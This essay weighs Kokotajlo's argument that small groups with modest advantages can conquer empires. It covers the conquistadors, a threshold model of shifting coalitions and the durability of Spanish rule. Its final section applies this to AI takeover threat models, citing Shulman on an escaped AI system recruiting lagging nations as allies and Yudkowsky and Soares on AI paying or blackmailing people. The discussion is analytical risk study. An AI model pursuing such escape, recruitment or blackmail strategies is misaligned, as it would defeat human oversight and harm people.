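Diamond suggested that writing gave the Spaniards an advantage because they could read about what people in other places had done. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk doubted this for several reasons. Pizarro was illiterate, and he was already in the Americas when Cortés took Mexico, so he could hear the story from people who had been there. The Mexica had writing, but it did not protect Moctezuma, and many literate European kings also walked into ambushes.

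Kokotajlo's alternative explanation was that the Spaniards, unlike the people they attacked, had met many unfamiliar societies. He imagined a group of Mexica spending twenty years as invisible observers in Spain and Hispaniola before Cortés arrived. He thought that what they learned would have allowed the Mexica to crush Cortés and much larger invasions after him, and that any conquest would have taken centuries, as it did in India.

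Kokotajlo also compared the Inca with Japan, which an American squadron under Matthew Perry came to force open in 1853. Japan was far behind in weapons, perhaps as far behind as the Inca had been. But its government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. Kokotajlo guessed that Japan's ruler had stayed well away from the Americans, then checked and found that this was true. Japan kept its independence and modernised. He didn't lean heavily on the example, because Japan's unity or American restraint might have mattered more than what its government knew. Perry also wanted a treaty, so Japan's survival is weak evidence of how it would have coped with an invader like Pizarro.

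Peru is better evidence. Atahualpa had never faced cavalry when he entered the square at Cajamarca. Less than four years later, Manco and his generals knew enough about cavalry to destroy four Spanish columns, though they still couldn't take Cuzco or Lima. Manco was even misled by what he knew, delaying his attack on Cuzco partly because he respected the horses.

The Mexica also seem to have found experience easier to gain than to use. Kokotajlo concluded from reading Prescott that their best option was to master the pike. They tried long spears, but had little time for the drill that a pike formation requires.

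This explanation is weaker for the ports the Portuguese seized. Rulers around the Indian Ocean had watched the Portuguese since 1498 and had long dealt with foreign merchants and rival navies. Albuquerque knew more than they did about how to seize a harbour, but his advantage in knowledge was much smaller than Pizarro's over Atahualpa.

### A gap of thousands of years

Kokotajlo's argument requires the Iberians' technology and cunning to have been "better but not that much better" than their opponents'. The military historian Bret Devereaux disagrees about the Americas. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a blog series about a strategy game set in this period, he writes that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies, though Native American technology outside war often was not behind.

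Devereaux calls the outcome "wildly overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. He lists disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and dense, disciplined formations, and argues that any one of them would have given almost any complex farming society of the Old World an advantage likely to be overwhelming. He gives little weight to guns. Apart from the ships, the decisive technologies were ancient, and a Roman legion or a Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages fifteen centuries earlier if it could have crossed the ocean. Whoever first found a way to get an army across was very likely to conquer the Americas.

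In an extract from *Fifth Sun* printed in Page 99 Test (2019), Townsend explains how such a gap could arise. She notes that people in the Old World had been full-time farmers for ten thousand years. Farming supports larger populations, which produce more inventions. *Burying the White Gods* follows Diamond in tracing the difference to wild plants, not intelligence. The Fertile Crescent had wheat and peas, which were worth farming from the start. Maize comes from teosinte, a grass with tiny bunches of seeds, and people needed millennia of part-time cultivation to turn it into a crop they could live on.

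When a reader raised Devereaux's view with Kokotajlo, he saw no strong conflict with his own. He agreed that technology was the main factor, and asked whether 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have done just as well. The two agree on most of the facts but judge the Spaniards' equipment by different standards. Kokotajlo compares it with imaginary weapons against which there is no defence, so steel and horses seem modest to him. Devereaux considers how long the Old World had taken to develop it.

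The argument depends on how much the equipment helped in a fight, which varied enormously. Townsend writes that three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout. In 1536, seventy riders moved freely through a valley full of Inca troops, but that same year Quizo's men wiped out whole Spanish columns with boulders. At Kokotajlo's talk, the AI researcher Daniel Filan suggested that armour enemy weapons can't pierce is a kind of god-like power, since its wearer can do harm without suffering any. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for local cotton, that plenty of them died anyway, and that the enemy nearly wiped them out several times.

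These near-disasters also count against Devereaux's claim that any one advantage would have been enough. Cortés had steel, horses and about 1,300 Spaniards in June 1520, and the Mexica still drove him out. But Devereaux is comparing whole societies, as Townsend is when she calls the conquest inevitable. The Old World may have been bound to conquer Mexico eventually, even if any particular band of 500 men was likely to fail.

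If Devereaux is right about the size of the gap, the American cases show only that a small number of people with a very large advantage can bring down an empire, given allies and reinforcements. Kokotajlo would then have to rely on the Portuguese for his claim that a small advantage is enough. Devereaux puts Europe at roughly the level of the large Eurasian states until the late 1700s, and says that Europeans often held their early forts only because local rulers allowed it. The Portuguese had a smaller advantage than the Spaniards, but they took cities rather than empires, so Kokotajlo has no clear example of a small force with a small advantage taking a large state.

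### Conquest as a growing coalition

By June 2020 Kokotajlo had a more developed account of these conquests, describing military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, an invader beats one rival, gains allies, and uses them against the next rival. People obey whoever they expect others to obey, so the invader has to seem more likely to be obeyed than the existing ruler. Game theorists use the term "Schelling point" for an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

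Sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model of collective behaviour makes this more exact. In the model, each person joins in once enough others have. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will riot if one person already is, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone riots. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots, though the two crowds are almost identical.

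The same method works for an empire with tributaries. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real war. Ten tributary cities have 10,000 warriors each, and their overlord has 50,000 of its own. A newcomer arrives with a force worth 5,000 warriors. Each city will change sides once the coalition against the overlord is large enough to make that seem safe. City *n* joins when the coalition reaches

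5,000 + 10,000(*n* − 1).

The first city's threshold is 5,000, so it joins when the newcomer arrives. The coalition then has 15,000, which meets the second city's threshold. That city brings it to 25,000, which meets the third city's threshold, and so on. After the fifth city joins, the coalition is stronger than the overlord's own army. After the tenth, it has 105,000.

Suppose the second city is slightly more cautious and won't join until the coalition has 20,000 warriors. The coalition stops at 15,000, because the third city is waiting for 25,000. The overlord keeps nine of its ten tributaries and can field 140,000 warriors.

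| Newcomer's strength | Second city's threshold | Cities that join | Final coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 10 | 105,000 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 10 | 110,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 5,000, with 5,000 more arriving later | 20,000 | 10 | 110,000 |
| 4,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

Doubling the newcomer's strength in the original case adds only 5,000 to the final coalition, while making one city slightly more cautious removes 90,000, so the outcome depends mostly on how willing the cities are to switch sides. The newcomer's size still matters because a force just too small to win over the first city gains no allies, as the last row shows. A technical edge matters for the same reason. Five hundred men count as 5,000 only if each is worth ten local warriors, and if each is worth nine, the first city doesn't switch.

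The model may also explain why reinforcements mattered more than their numbers would imply. In the stalled case, 5,000 extra men are far too few to beat the overlord, but enough to get the second city to join, and the other cities then follow. Ships from the Caribbean seem to have had a similar effect around Lake Texcoco in 1521. The expectation of reinforcements could help too. Kokotajlo noticed that all three commanders gained from claiming to represent a powerful kingdom that would soon send more troops. Cortés made this claim while he was a rebel, though, and the next large force to arrive had come to arrest him.

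Both sides in Mexico acted as though they understood this. The Mexica offered tribute relief, and Cortés burned towns that dealt with them. The model also fits the failures fairly well. In China, nobody important was ready to join an invader. The Mapuche had no overlord for others to desert. In Kandy, the Portuguese lost whole armies when their local soldiers changed sides.

This way of thinking undermines a figure Kokotajlo likes to use. He had said that, seeing the conquistadors' assets on paper, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they beat empires 10,000 times their size. A reader objected that a multiplier was the wrong measure, because if each conquest helps with the next, conquest spreads like an epidemic. Once the invader's advantage passes some threshold, the final extent depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. The reader compared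 this to billionaires, who aren't a million times cleverer or luckier than anyone else but run businesses that can grow as large as the market. Kokotajlo agreed and called his own idea a non-starter. The ratio of 10,000 to one therefore reflects the size of the Aztec and Inca empires more than the strength of the men who attacked them.

This growth must have a limit, since nobody has conquered the world. Another reader estimated that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Kokotajlo attributed the limit to slower communication over long distances and to coalitions losing cohesion as their enemies become weaker and more remote.

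The model fits Cajamarca badly. Pizarro captured Atahualpa first and gathered most of his own allies afterwards, so for eight months he controlled the Inca armies through Atahualpa's orders instead of competing with him for support. The model also assumes that cities chose sides only by comparing numbers, but Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades with no prospect of winning. Restall regards the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, which fits Tlaxcala and Texcoco better than the idea that cautious towns waited to see who was ahead.

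The arithmetic also doesn't explain who rules once the overlord has fallen. In the illustration, the newcomer supplies less than 5% of the winning army, so the ten cities, with 100,000 warriors between them, could have made him leave after the victory.

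## Why Spanish rule lasted three centuries

The allies who besieged Tenochtitlan with Cortés outnumbered the Spaniards by dozens to one but did not turn on them when the city fell. Spain held central Mexico until 1821 and most of Peru until 1824, with very few regular troops. Before the 1760s New Spain, the viceroyalty that included Mexico, had only a few thousand, most of them in ports and frontier forts. Spain started building a proper army there only after Britain captured Havana in 1762. The conquered peoples remained a majority throughout, and around 1800 they still made up roughly 60% of the population in both New Spain and Peru.

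The Spaniards' native allies in 1521 had no common plan for after the war. Tlaxcala had fought to be rid of Tenochtitlan and had no reason to want Texcoco in its place. The Spaniards also offered their allies more campaigns, and thousands of Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas marched with Spanish captains to Guatemala and elsewhere, hoping for land and plunder.

In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one reader guessed that holding a conquered region costs about as much as it yields, because the conqueror has to garrison it. Someone replied that empires would hardly exist if that were true. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how Spain kept the cost so low.

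### Ruling through local lords

In central Mexico the Spaniards kept the altepetl and based their own administrative units on it. James Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992), which draws on Nahuatl documents, shows that an altepetl usually became one encomienda, then one parish, and then one town with a Spanish-style council. Its ruler went on collecting tribute and calling out labourers, and often became governor of the new council. Members of the old royal family governed the indigenous part of Mexico City for much of the time until 1565.

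In the Andes the Spaniards relied on the kurakas, the hereditary lords of local communities. The kurakas had organised labour for the Inca state under a rotation system called the mita, and they went on to organise labour for the Spaniards.

Indirect rule let a few Spanish officials tax a province without speaking its language. It also gave native lords a reason to keep the peace. A lord who delivered the tribute kept his land, his servants and his own exemption from tribute, while one who fell short could go to prison. But people trusted their lord less when they saw him press them for tribute on the Spaniards' behalf, so the system gradually weakened the lords' authority, which it relied on.

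The encomienda, a grant of tribute and labour, gave settlers a stake in Spanish rule. A few hundred Spaniards in Mexico, and about as many in Peru, held these grants. In return they had to keep a horse and weapons, defend the province and pay for a priest. The Crown got a militia for almost nothing, but it risked creating a class of armed lords who might stop obeying it.

In 1542 the Crown issued the New Laws, which banned new encomiendas and ordered existing ones to lapse when the holder died. After Gonzalo Pizarro's rebellion in Peru, the Crown dropped the ban on inheritance and curbed the holders more gradually. It barred them from demanding labour, fixed the tribute they could take and sent magistrates called corregidores to govern the provinces. Encomiendas also lost value as the people who paid tribute died. By 1600 most of the tribute in central Mexico went to the Crown.

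### Courts and rewards

Spanish law divided colonial subjects into a "republic of Indians" and a "republic of Spaniards", with separate town governments and different duties. *Bargaining for Absolutism* (Irigoin and Grafe, 2008) describes indigenous communities paying tribute and in effect keeping their communal lands in return.

Indigenous communities defended their lands in court. In 1592 the viceroy established a General Indian Court in Mexico City, which lasted until 1820. Each tributary household paid half a real a year, a sixteenth of a peso, towards its costs, so villagers could sue a Spaniard, their own governor or the next village without paying a lawyer. They often lost, and local officials ignored many rulings in their favour, but they won often enough to keep suing.

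In *Peru's Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* (1982), the historian Steve Stern studied similar lawsuits around Huamanga, in the Peruvian highlands. Communities there became so good at litigation that they reduced their labour quotas and held up deliveries of workers. But each community sued for itself, and its success depended on Spanish judges. Stern thought this made a joint attack on Spanish rule less likely. The lawsuits also set villages against each other, since a great many were boundary disputes between neighbours.

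The Crown rewarded the peoples who had helped it. Tlaxcalan nobles travelled to Spain to plead their case, and in 1535 their city received a coat of arms and a promise that the Crown would never grant it to an encomendero. Tlaxcala still had to deliver maize every year and send labourers to build the Spanish city of Puebla, and its council spent much of the century petitioning against such demands. In Peru, the Cañari who had settled in Cuzco were exempt from tribute and served as guards. The Crown gave up little by granting these privileges. They were valuable only as long as other indigenous people lacked them, so Tlaxcala had a good reason to defend the system that set it apart.

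### Resettlement, mines and the Church

The Andes changed more abruptly. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo, who had destroyed the Inca refuge at Vilcabamba, ordered more than a million people to leave their scattered hamlets for new towns laid out on a grid. Officials could count and tax them more easily there, and priests could watch them. Many people later drifted back to their old homes, but the new towns often survived as the centres of communities.

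Toledo also turned the mita into a labour draft for the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Each year about 13,500 men, roughly one in seven of the adult men in the provinces subject to the draft, had to go there with their families, some walking for weeks. A man who left his community and settled elsewhere as an outsider was exempt. So many did this that by the 1680s outsiders may have made up nearly half of the indigenous men in parts of the southern Andes. Flight was probably safer than rebellion, and it also broke up the communities that might have rebelled and left those who stayed to fill the quota.

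Friars began mass baptisms in Mexico in the 1520s and took noblemen's sons into their schools, where the boys learned Spanish and Latin and sometimes denounced their own parents' worship. Conversion helped nobles keep their rank under Spanish rule, although the Church barred nearly all of them from the priesthood. But it did not end belief in the old gods among ordinary people. In the 1560s, preachers of the Taki Onqoy movement told Andean villagers that their old gods were about to defeat the Christian one and drive out the Spaniards.

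Marriage tied some of the highest-ranking Aztec and Inca families to the conquerors. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel married three Spaniards in turn and held a large encomienda. In Peru, Beatriz, the daughter of the Inca ruler Sayri Tupac, married Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured her uncle Tupac Amaru. Their daughter became a Spanish marquise. Such marriages deprived any future revolt of possible leaders, though they involved very few people.

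### How many people died

Mexico's population fell enormously in the century after the conquest, but nobody knows how large it was to start with. *Demographic Disaster in Mexico*, a table of the main estimates, includes these:

| Estimate | Decline | Millions in 1519 | Millions in 1595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblat | 22% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Aguirre Beltrán | 56% | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Zambardino | 64–89% | 5–10 | 1.1–1.7 |
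| Cook and Simpson | 71–80% | 10.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Cook and Borah | Up to 95% | 18–30 | 1.4 |

The highest population estimate for 1595 is about three times the lowest, while for 1519 it is nearly seven times the lowest. The Spaniards had been counting tribute payers for decades by 1595, but there was no such count for 1519. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah instead worked from pictorial lists of the cloth and maize that towns had owed the Mexica as tribute. To estimate population from these lists, they had to assume how often each town paid, how much each family owed and how large a family was. Because the calculation combines these assumptions by multiplication and division, small errors in each can compound into a very large error in the result.

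*Royal Revenues and Indian Population in New Spain, ca. 1620-1646* lists estimates of the Indian population of central Mexico that fall from 25.2 million in 1518 to 16.8 million in 1532, 6.3 million in 1548, 2.65 million in 1568 and 1.075 million in 1605. More recent scholars have mostly settled on a lower starting population. Storey cites 1992 estimates of 16 and 17.2 million, and says the choice seems to come down to "the philosophy and intuitions of individual researchers".

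The estimates for Peru are just as uncertain. Noble David Cook's best-known estimates put the population of roughly the area of modern Peru at about 9 million in 1520 and 600,000 in 1620, a fall of 93%. Other estimates for the Inca lands before the conquest range from about 3 million to more than 30 million. A loss of well over half seems likely in both regions, but the common claim that 90% died depends on a high starting figure.

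### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

Smallpox in 1520 was the first of Mexico's great epidemics. Two later ones, which Nahuatl speakers called cocoliztli, or pestilence, probably killed more people. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that 5 to 15 million people died in 1545–1548, up to 80% of the native population, and 2 to 2.5 million in 1576–1578, about half of those left.

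These totals are uncertain because the population estimates are uncertain. By Cook and Borah's estimates, central Mexico had 2.65 million people in 1568 and 1.9 million in 1585, so an epidemic between those dates can't have killed 2 million. Acuna-Soto and colleagues used an older series by Cook and Lesley Simpson, which gives a larger surviving population. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 million dead for the two epidemics together.

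Francisco Hernández, the king's physician in New Spain, examined victims of the epidemic in 1576. He described high fever, a black tongue, dark urine, swellings behind the ears, and blood pouring from the nose, eyes and mouth. Patients often died within three or four days. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that no European or African disease known to be in Mexico at the time fits these symptoms. The epidemics also largely spared the hot coasts, where a disease arriving by ship should have struck first. The researchers suspect a native virus carried by rodents in the highlands.

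Their other evidence is from tree rings, which show that both epidemics occurred during the worst drought in north central Mexico in 600 years. They argue that drought crowded the rodents around the remaining food and water, where the virus spread among them, and that the rodents multiplied and moved into fields and houses when rain returned. The epidemic of 1545 did begin in a brief wet spell. A 1993 hantavirus outbreak in the southwestern United States followed the same pattern, after rain increased the number of deer mice tenfold. Their explanation fits the timing well, but nobody has found the virus.

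Geneticists have found a different candidate, *Salmonella* Paratyphi C, a bacterium that causes enteric fever, a disease like typhoid. In *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico* (2018), Vågene, Herbig and colleagues tested DNA from teeth at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in Oaxaca, the only known cemetery with a historical link to the 1545 epidemic. They found the bacterium in ten of the 24 people tested from the epidemic burials, and in none of the five tested who were buried there before the Spaniards came. They called it a "strong candidate" for the cause of the deaths at that site.

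The bacterium could well have come from Europe. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* cites an earlier find of Paratyphi C in a thirteenth-century Norwegian skeleton. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona (Spain)* reports that one of the besieging soldiers carried the lineage found in Mexico. He died a century after the epidemic, however, so his infection can't show which way the disease travelled.

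Blevins and colleagues consider the cause of cocoliztli unsettled. Researchers have since found the same *Salmonella* in colonial burials unconnected to an epidemic, and enteric fever doesn't usually kill in three or four days. Many of the viruses that cause haemorrhagic fevers, including hantaviruses, have RNA genomes, and RNA does not survive in old bones. The Teposcolula study, which relied on ancient DNA, therefore could not have detected the kind of virus that Acuna-Soto and colleagues proposed.

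### What depopulation did to resistance

Each epidemic killed people who might have fought the Spaniards, along with elders and nobles who remembered life before the conquest. Villages shrank until they could no longer farm all their land, and Spaniards took it over for cattle and wheat. Officials merged the remnants of neighbouring villages into one. Survivors often had to cover the tribute and labour of the dead until officials next counted the villagers, which left them little time or food to organise a revolt. Meanwhile, more Spaniards and enslaved Africans arrived.

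Spanish rule partly caused the population losses that helped sustain it. Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that the encomienda made people more vulnerable to infection by overworking them and feeding them badly. Toledo's towns may have helped diseases spread by putting more people close together. The slave trade also brought diseases, and *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* traces viruses in colonial burials to it. Hoffman argues that conquest then kept the population from recovering. But if cocoliztli was a native virus and drought triggered its spread, an epidemic might still have occurred in 1545 without the Spaniards, though probably a smaller one.

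Depopulation can't fully explain why Spain stayed in control. The indigenous population of central Mexico began to grow again around the mid-seventeenth century, and Spain ruled the region for more than 150 years after that.

### Why village revolts stayed small

Revolts were common. William Taylor's *Drinking, Homicide, and Rebellion in Colonial Mexican Villages* (1979) examines 142 uprisings in central Mexico and Oaxaca between 1680 and 1811. Nearly all involved a single village, and most were over within a day or two. They usually began when an outsider came to raise a tax, measure land or arrest a local official. The whole village turned out with stones and farm tools, and women led the attack in at least a quarter of cases. The crowd beat the visiting official or broke open the jail, and then often sent someone to negotiate.

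After a village riot, Spanish judges tended to punish a few ringleaders and pardon everyone else, and sometimes they gave the village what it wanted. They had few soldiers to do anything harsher, and a dead or fugitive villager paid no tribute. Villagers learned that a short riot could get rid of a bad official, while a longer one would bring troops. They were also loyal to their own village, which had its own council, saint and land, and they often fought the next village in court.

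Larger revolts did happen, mostly where Spanish control was weak. In 1680 the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico killed about 400 settlers and friars and kept the Spaniards out for twelve years. In 1712 more than twenty Maya towns in Chiapas rose together after a girl reported a vision of the Virgin Mary, and soldiers from Guatemala put down the revolt within months. Neither revolt spread to the centre of the empire.

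### Túpac Amaru II

The great exception began near Cuzco in November 1780. José Gabriel Condorcanqui was a kuraka who ran mule trains on the road to Potosí. He claimed descent from Túpac Amaru, the Inca ruler whom Toledo had executed in 1572, and took his name. Like many kurakas, he had first tried the courts. He spent months in Lima asking officials to excuse his communities from the Potosí mita, but they refused.

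By then several burdens had grown heavier. Corregidores forced villagers to buy mules, cloth and other goods at inflated prices. The Crown had raised the sales tax, extended it to staples such as dried potatoes and dried meat, and set up new internal customs posts. Irigoin and Grafe note that these taxes had already caused widespread unrest in the highlands. They cite David Garrett, a historian of the Inca nobility, who considers the riots of those years fundamentally reformist because the rioters complained of bad officials and appealed to the king.

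Túpac Amaru II started the same way. He seized the local corregidor, Antonio de Arriaga, announced he was acting on the king's orders, and had Arriaga hanged in front of a crowd. He called for an end to the forced sales, the mita and the new taxes, and for a high court in Cuzco. He also offered freedom to slaves who joined him, and appealed to creoles (people of Spanish descent born in the Americas) as countrymen. Historians still disagree about how far he meant to go. Spaniards said they had found a proclamation among his papers that named him king of Peru, but he never published it.

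On 18 November 1780, Túpac Amaru II's followers destroyed a force of several hundred militiamen at Sangarará and burned the church where its men had taken shelter. The bishop of Cuzco excommunicated him, and most creoles turned against him. At the end of December he surrounded Cuzco with perhaps 40,000 people, but failed to take it and withdrew in January.

Indigenous nobles did much to save the city. Mateo Pumacahua, the kuraka of Chinchero, led thousands of his own people against the rebels, and most of Cuzco's Inca nobles stayed loyal to Spain. Many of them saw Condorcanqui as a provincial upstart with a doubtful pedigree. They also held titles, land and tax exemptions from the Crown, which a successful revolt under a rival Inca would have put at risk. The army that came from Lima in March had about 17,000 men, most of them Andean.

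That army captured Túpac Amaru in April 1781. On 18 May, in the square where his ancestor had died, he watched executioners kill his wife, Micaela Bastidas, who had run the rebels' supplies, and one of their sons. The executioners then tried to have four horses pull him apart, and when that failed they beheaded him.

The war got worse afterwards. His cousin Diego Cristóbal kept fighting around Lake Titicaca, while an Aymara leader, Túpac Katari, besieged La Paz for months. Their followers were less willing to spare creoles, and royal troops killed captives and villagers in large numbers. Diego Cristóbal accepted a pardon early in 1782, but the authorities executed him in 1783. Nobody counted the dead, but the usual estimate is about 100,000, most of them indigenous.

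The rebellion failed partly because many of the people it might have united opposed it. Spain then granted several of its demands, abolishing the forced sales and giving Cuzco a high court. It also restricted the hereditary rights of kurakas and banned Inca dress, portraits of the Inca kings and plays in Quechua, so officials evidently thought memories of the Inca state could still be dangerous 250 years after the conquest.

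### Bargaining and coercion

The economic historians Regina Grafe and Alejandra Irigoin think that Spain's empire lasted because it bargained. *Bargaining for absolutism* argues that the Crown barely controlled its own revenue and acted mainly as an arbiter, which would explain why it faced so few serious challenges from within. Officials who disliked a royal order could declare that they obeyed it but would not carry it out until the king was better informed. Earlier historians had described a strong monarchy that gave orders from Madrid and carried off America's wealth.

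*A Stakeholder Empire* (Grafe and Irigoin 2008) relies mainly on treasury accounts. They show that the share of colonial spending that went to Spain fell from about 12% around 1730 to just under 4% in the late 1790s. About a third of all spending consisted of transfers between colonial treasuries. Private merchants carried this money, often used it to buy goods to sell on the way, and kept a good part of the profit. Wealthy creoles therefore had a stake in the empire's survival.

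The Crown's attempts to raise taxes support this view, at least for the elites. In Cuba, royal ministers negotiated with planters and merchants in the 1760s and got higher taxes in exchange for freer trade. In New Granada, now Colombia, an official who simply imposed higher taxes provoked the Comunero revolt of 1781. The archbishop talked the rebels into going home, and the government dropped the increase. The next year, it executed José Antonio Galán, who had led a more radical group of poor rebels.

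In the southern Andes, the Crown answered the same kind of protest with an army. Irigoin and Grafe's explanation is that the Crown had to bargain with powerful local elites but could use force against indigenous people, who had little representation. This concession limits their theory considerably, because bargaining explains much less about why the conquered peoples put up with Spain than about why the colonists did.

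The transfers also took money from some districts. In the late 1790s the La Paz treasury sent away a net average of 5.72 pesos per inhabitant and the Cuzco treasury 5.17, while Buenos Aires received 19.85. Grafe and Irigoin write that indigenous tribute seems to have been an unusually large source of income in La Paz, Cuzco and other districts that paid in, but that this needs more research. If so, tribute from Andean villages helped pay for the loyalty of coastal merchants.

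*Was the Spanish Empire Not So Bad After All?* (Francis 2021) objects that treasury accounts miss most of the silver that left the colonies. Between 1785 and 1789 the treasuries sent 11.8 million pesos to Spain, while private merchants shipped about 116 million. Colonists were using this silver to buy European goods at prices that Spain's trade monopoly had driven up. This is a strong objection to the claim that the empire was not extractive, although only the inflated part of the price counts as extraction, because the colonists did get goods for their silver. It is a weaker objection to the claim about bargaining, because many of the merchants who profited lived in the colonies.

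Carlos Marichal, who replied to Irigoin and Grafe in the Hispanic American Historical Review (2008), had earlier read the growing transfers as a sign that the state was strong enough to make Mexico pay for the defence of the Caribbean. Military spending only modestly supports his view. Excluding transfers, it made up 28% of colonial spending in the late 1780s, and the accounts give no clear purpose for another 24%. In Spain, the military share was 60%. But a low military budget doesn't show that people obeyed willingly. Corregidores had jails, priests and landowners had whips, and kurakas rounded up men for the mines. Little of this would appear in the accounts as military spending.

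The two explanations are compatible because the Crown bargained with creoles and, on worse terms, with indigenous nobles and village councils, who then carried out most of the coercion. When this arrangement broke down, as it did in 1780, the Crown could still recruit enough Andean soldiers to win.

### 1808 and the creole wars

Spain lost its mainland colonies after Napoleon removed its king in 1808. He made Charles IV and his son Ferdinand VII give up the throne, held Ferdinand in France and gave Spain to his brother Joseph. Most of the empire refused to obey Joseph, but its people disagreed about who should rule in Ferdinand's name. Irigoin and Grafe suggest that the problem would have been simpler if the king had died, since another king could have replaced him. The Inca had faced a similar problem in 1532, when the Spanish held Atahualpa prisoner.

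Without the king to arbitrate, the parts of the empire fought over revenue, trade and representation. Creoles wanted a fair share of seats in the parliament at Cádiz, but Spain's deputies refused. Adelman (2008) argues in *An Age of Imperial Revolutions* that the empire's crisis came first and that movements for separate nations grew out of it. Few creoles had called for independence before 1808, which supports his argument.

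In Mexico the priest Miguel Hidalgo, a creole, began a revolt in September 1810 that soon drew tens of thousands of indigenous and mestizo followers. They killed several hundred Spaniards and creoles in Guanajuato, and most propertied creoles sided with the Crown. Royal troops captured and shot Hidalgo the next year. Mexico became independent in 1821, when Agustín de Iturbide, a creole officer who had spent years fighting the rebels, changed sides. A liberal revolution in Spain had alarmed the Mexican clergy and army, and he offered them a way to protect their privileges.

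Peru's creoles remembered Túpac Amaru and were among the last to break with Spain. But some revolted in Cuzco in 1814, and Pumacahua, then in his seventies, joined them against the Crown he had once helped to save. Royal troops executed him in 1815. Armies from Argentina and Colombia did much to free Peru, and won the last major battle at Ayacucho in December 1824. Indigenous soldiers, many of them conscripts, fought on both sides.

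Portugal lost most of its best harbours to rival powers, whereas Spain lost Mexico and Peru to people who were mostly descended from its own settlers and had already been running much of the empire.

### What the conquered peoples regained

The new republics declared indigenous people equal citizens and ended the Potosí mita. In 1816 Manuel Belgrano, a leader of Argentina's independence movement, proposed putting an Inca on the throne of a South American kingdom, but delegates ridiculed the idea. No republic restored an Inca or Mexica state. Tlaxcala did better than most indigenous states, becoming a separate territory of Mexico in 1824 and later a state.

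With equality, Indigenous people also lost protections, including their separate courts and, in many places, their own town councils. Peru abolished tribute in 1821, restored it under another name in 1826 because the government needed the money, and kept it until 1854. Bolívar ordered communal land divided into private plots and abolished the hereditary office of kuraka. Mexico passed a law against communal landholding in 1856. Landowners bought or seized much of the land villages had held under Spain, and some communities used their colonial titles to defend their land.

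The largest recovery of self-rule came through a new war, which began in 1847 when Maya in eastern Yucatán rose against the creole government. At one point they held most of the peninsula. They lost most of that territory but set up their own state around the town of Chan Santa Cruz, which survived until the Mexican army took the town in 1901.

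## Does the comparison hold for AI systems?

The conquistadors were free men with bodies, weapons and a home port that their victims could not reach. An AI system runs on computers that somebody else owns, in buildings that can be found, and the owners can switch it off. Some features of the conquests could still apply to AI, but each needs its own argument, because a factor that was important in Peru may have no equivalent for an AI system.

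### Borrowing other people's strength

Carl Shulman, who has been estimating the risk of an AI takeover since the 2000s, thinks the role of local allies carries over to AI. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he brought up the conquistadors himself and stressed that local factions had done most of the fighting. Human factions pursuing their own interests might similarly do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI system. Shulman finds this more plausible because something like it has happened before.

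Shulman's example of a likely ally is a country that has fallen behind in AI. A system that had escaped its developers could offer such a country the technology to catch up, in exchange for computers and workers under the system's control. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would worry about another one accepting first, and that the system could begin with benefits that were easy to check. Tlaxcala's rulers weren't stupid, but they had a powerful enemy next door and thought an alliance with dangerous strangers was better than facing it alone.

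Cortés needed at least 80 allies for every Spaniard at the siege of Tenochtitlan. Shulman thinks an AI system could manage with fewer if it made each one more effective. He points to the American wars in Iraq, where he estimates the ratio of losses in the opening battles at around 100 to 1, largely because American weapons hit their targets. In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo gave the example of a rifle that fires only when its camera calculates that the bullet will hit. A soldier could hold it around a corner without showing his head.

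Kokotajlo was addressing people who say that an AI system in control of North Korea, for instance, would lose to the United States and China. He replied that Spanish equipment hadn't looked decisive on paper either. But the Spaniards' advantage lasted because the Mexica could not breed horses or make gunpowder within two years. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the American military was already looking into aiming aids for rifles. An AI-assisted army would need a lead that its enemies couldn't buy or copy in time, and better rifles alone would probably not provide one. He also expects an AI takeover to be mostly non-military, so recruiting allies matters more to his case than weapons do.

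An AI system that argued well might find recruiting easier. Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale with propaganda. Shulman was more cautious because people resist persuasion a good deal. He thought persuasion might tip the balance only in combination with other tools. Tlaxcala joined Cortés when it had just fought him and watched him burn its villages, not because he was eloquent.

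Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expect AI systems to begin by getting people to act for them. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think AI systems could pay or blackmail people. They mention Truth Terminal, an AI model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. That shows an AI system can attract money, but donating to an AI system is very different from fighting for one.

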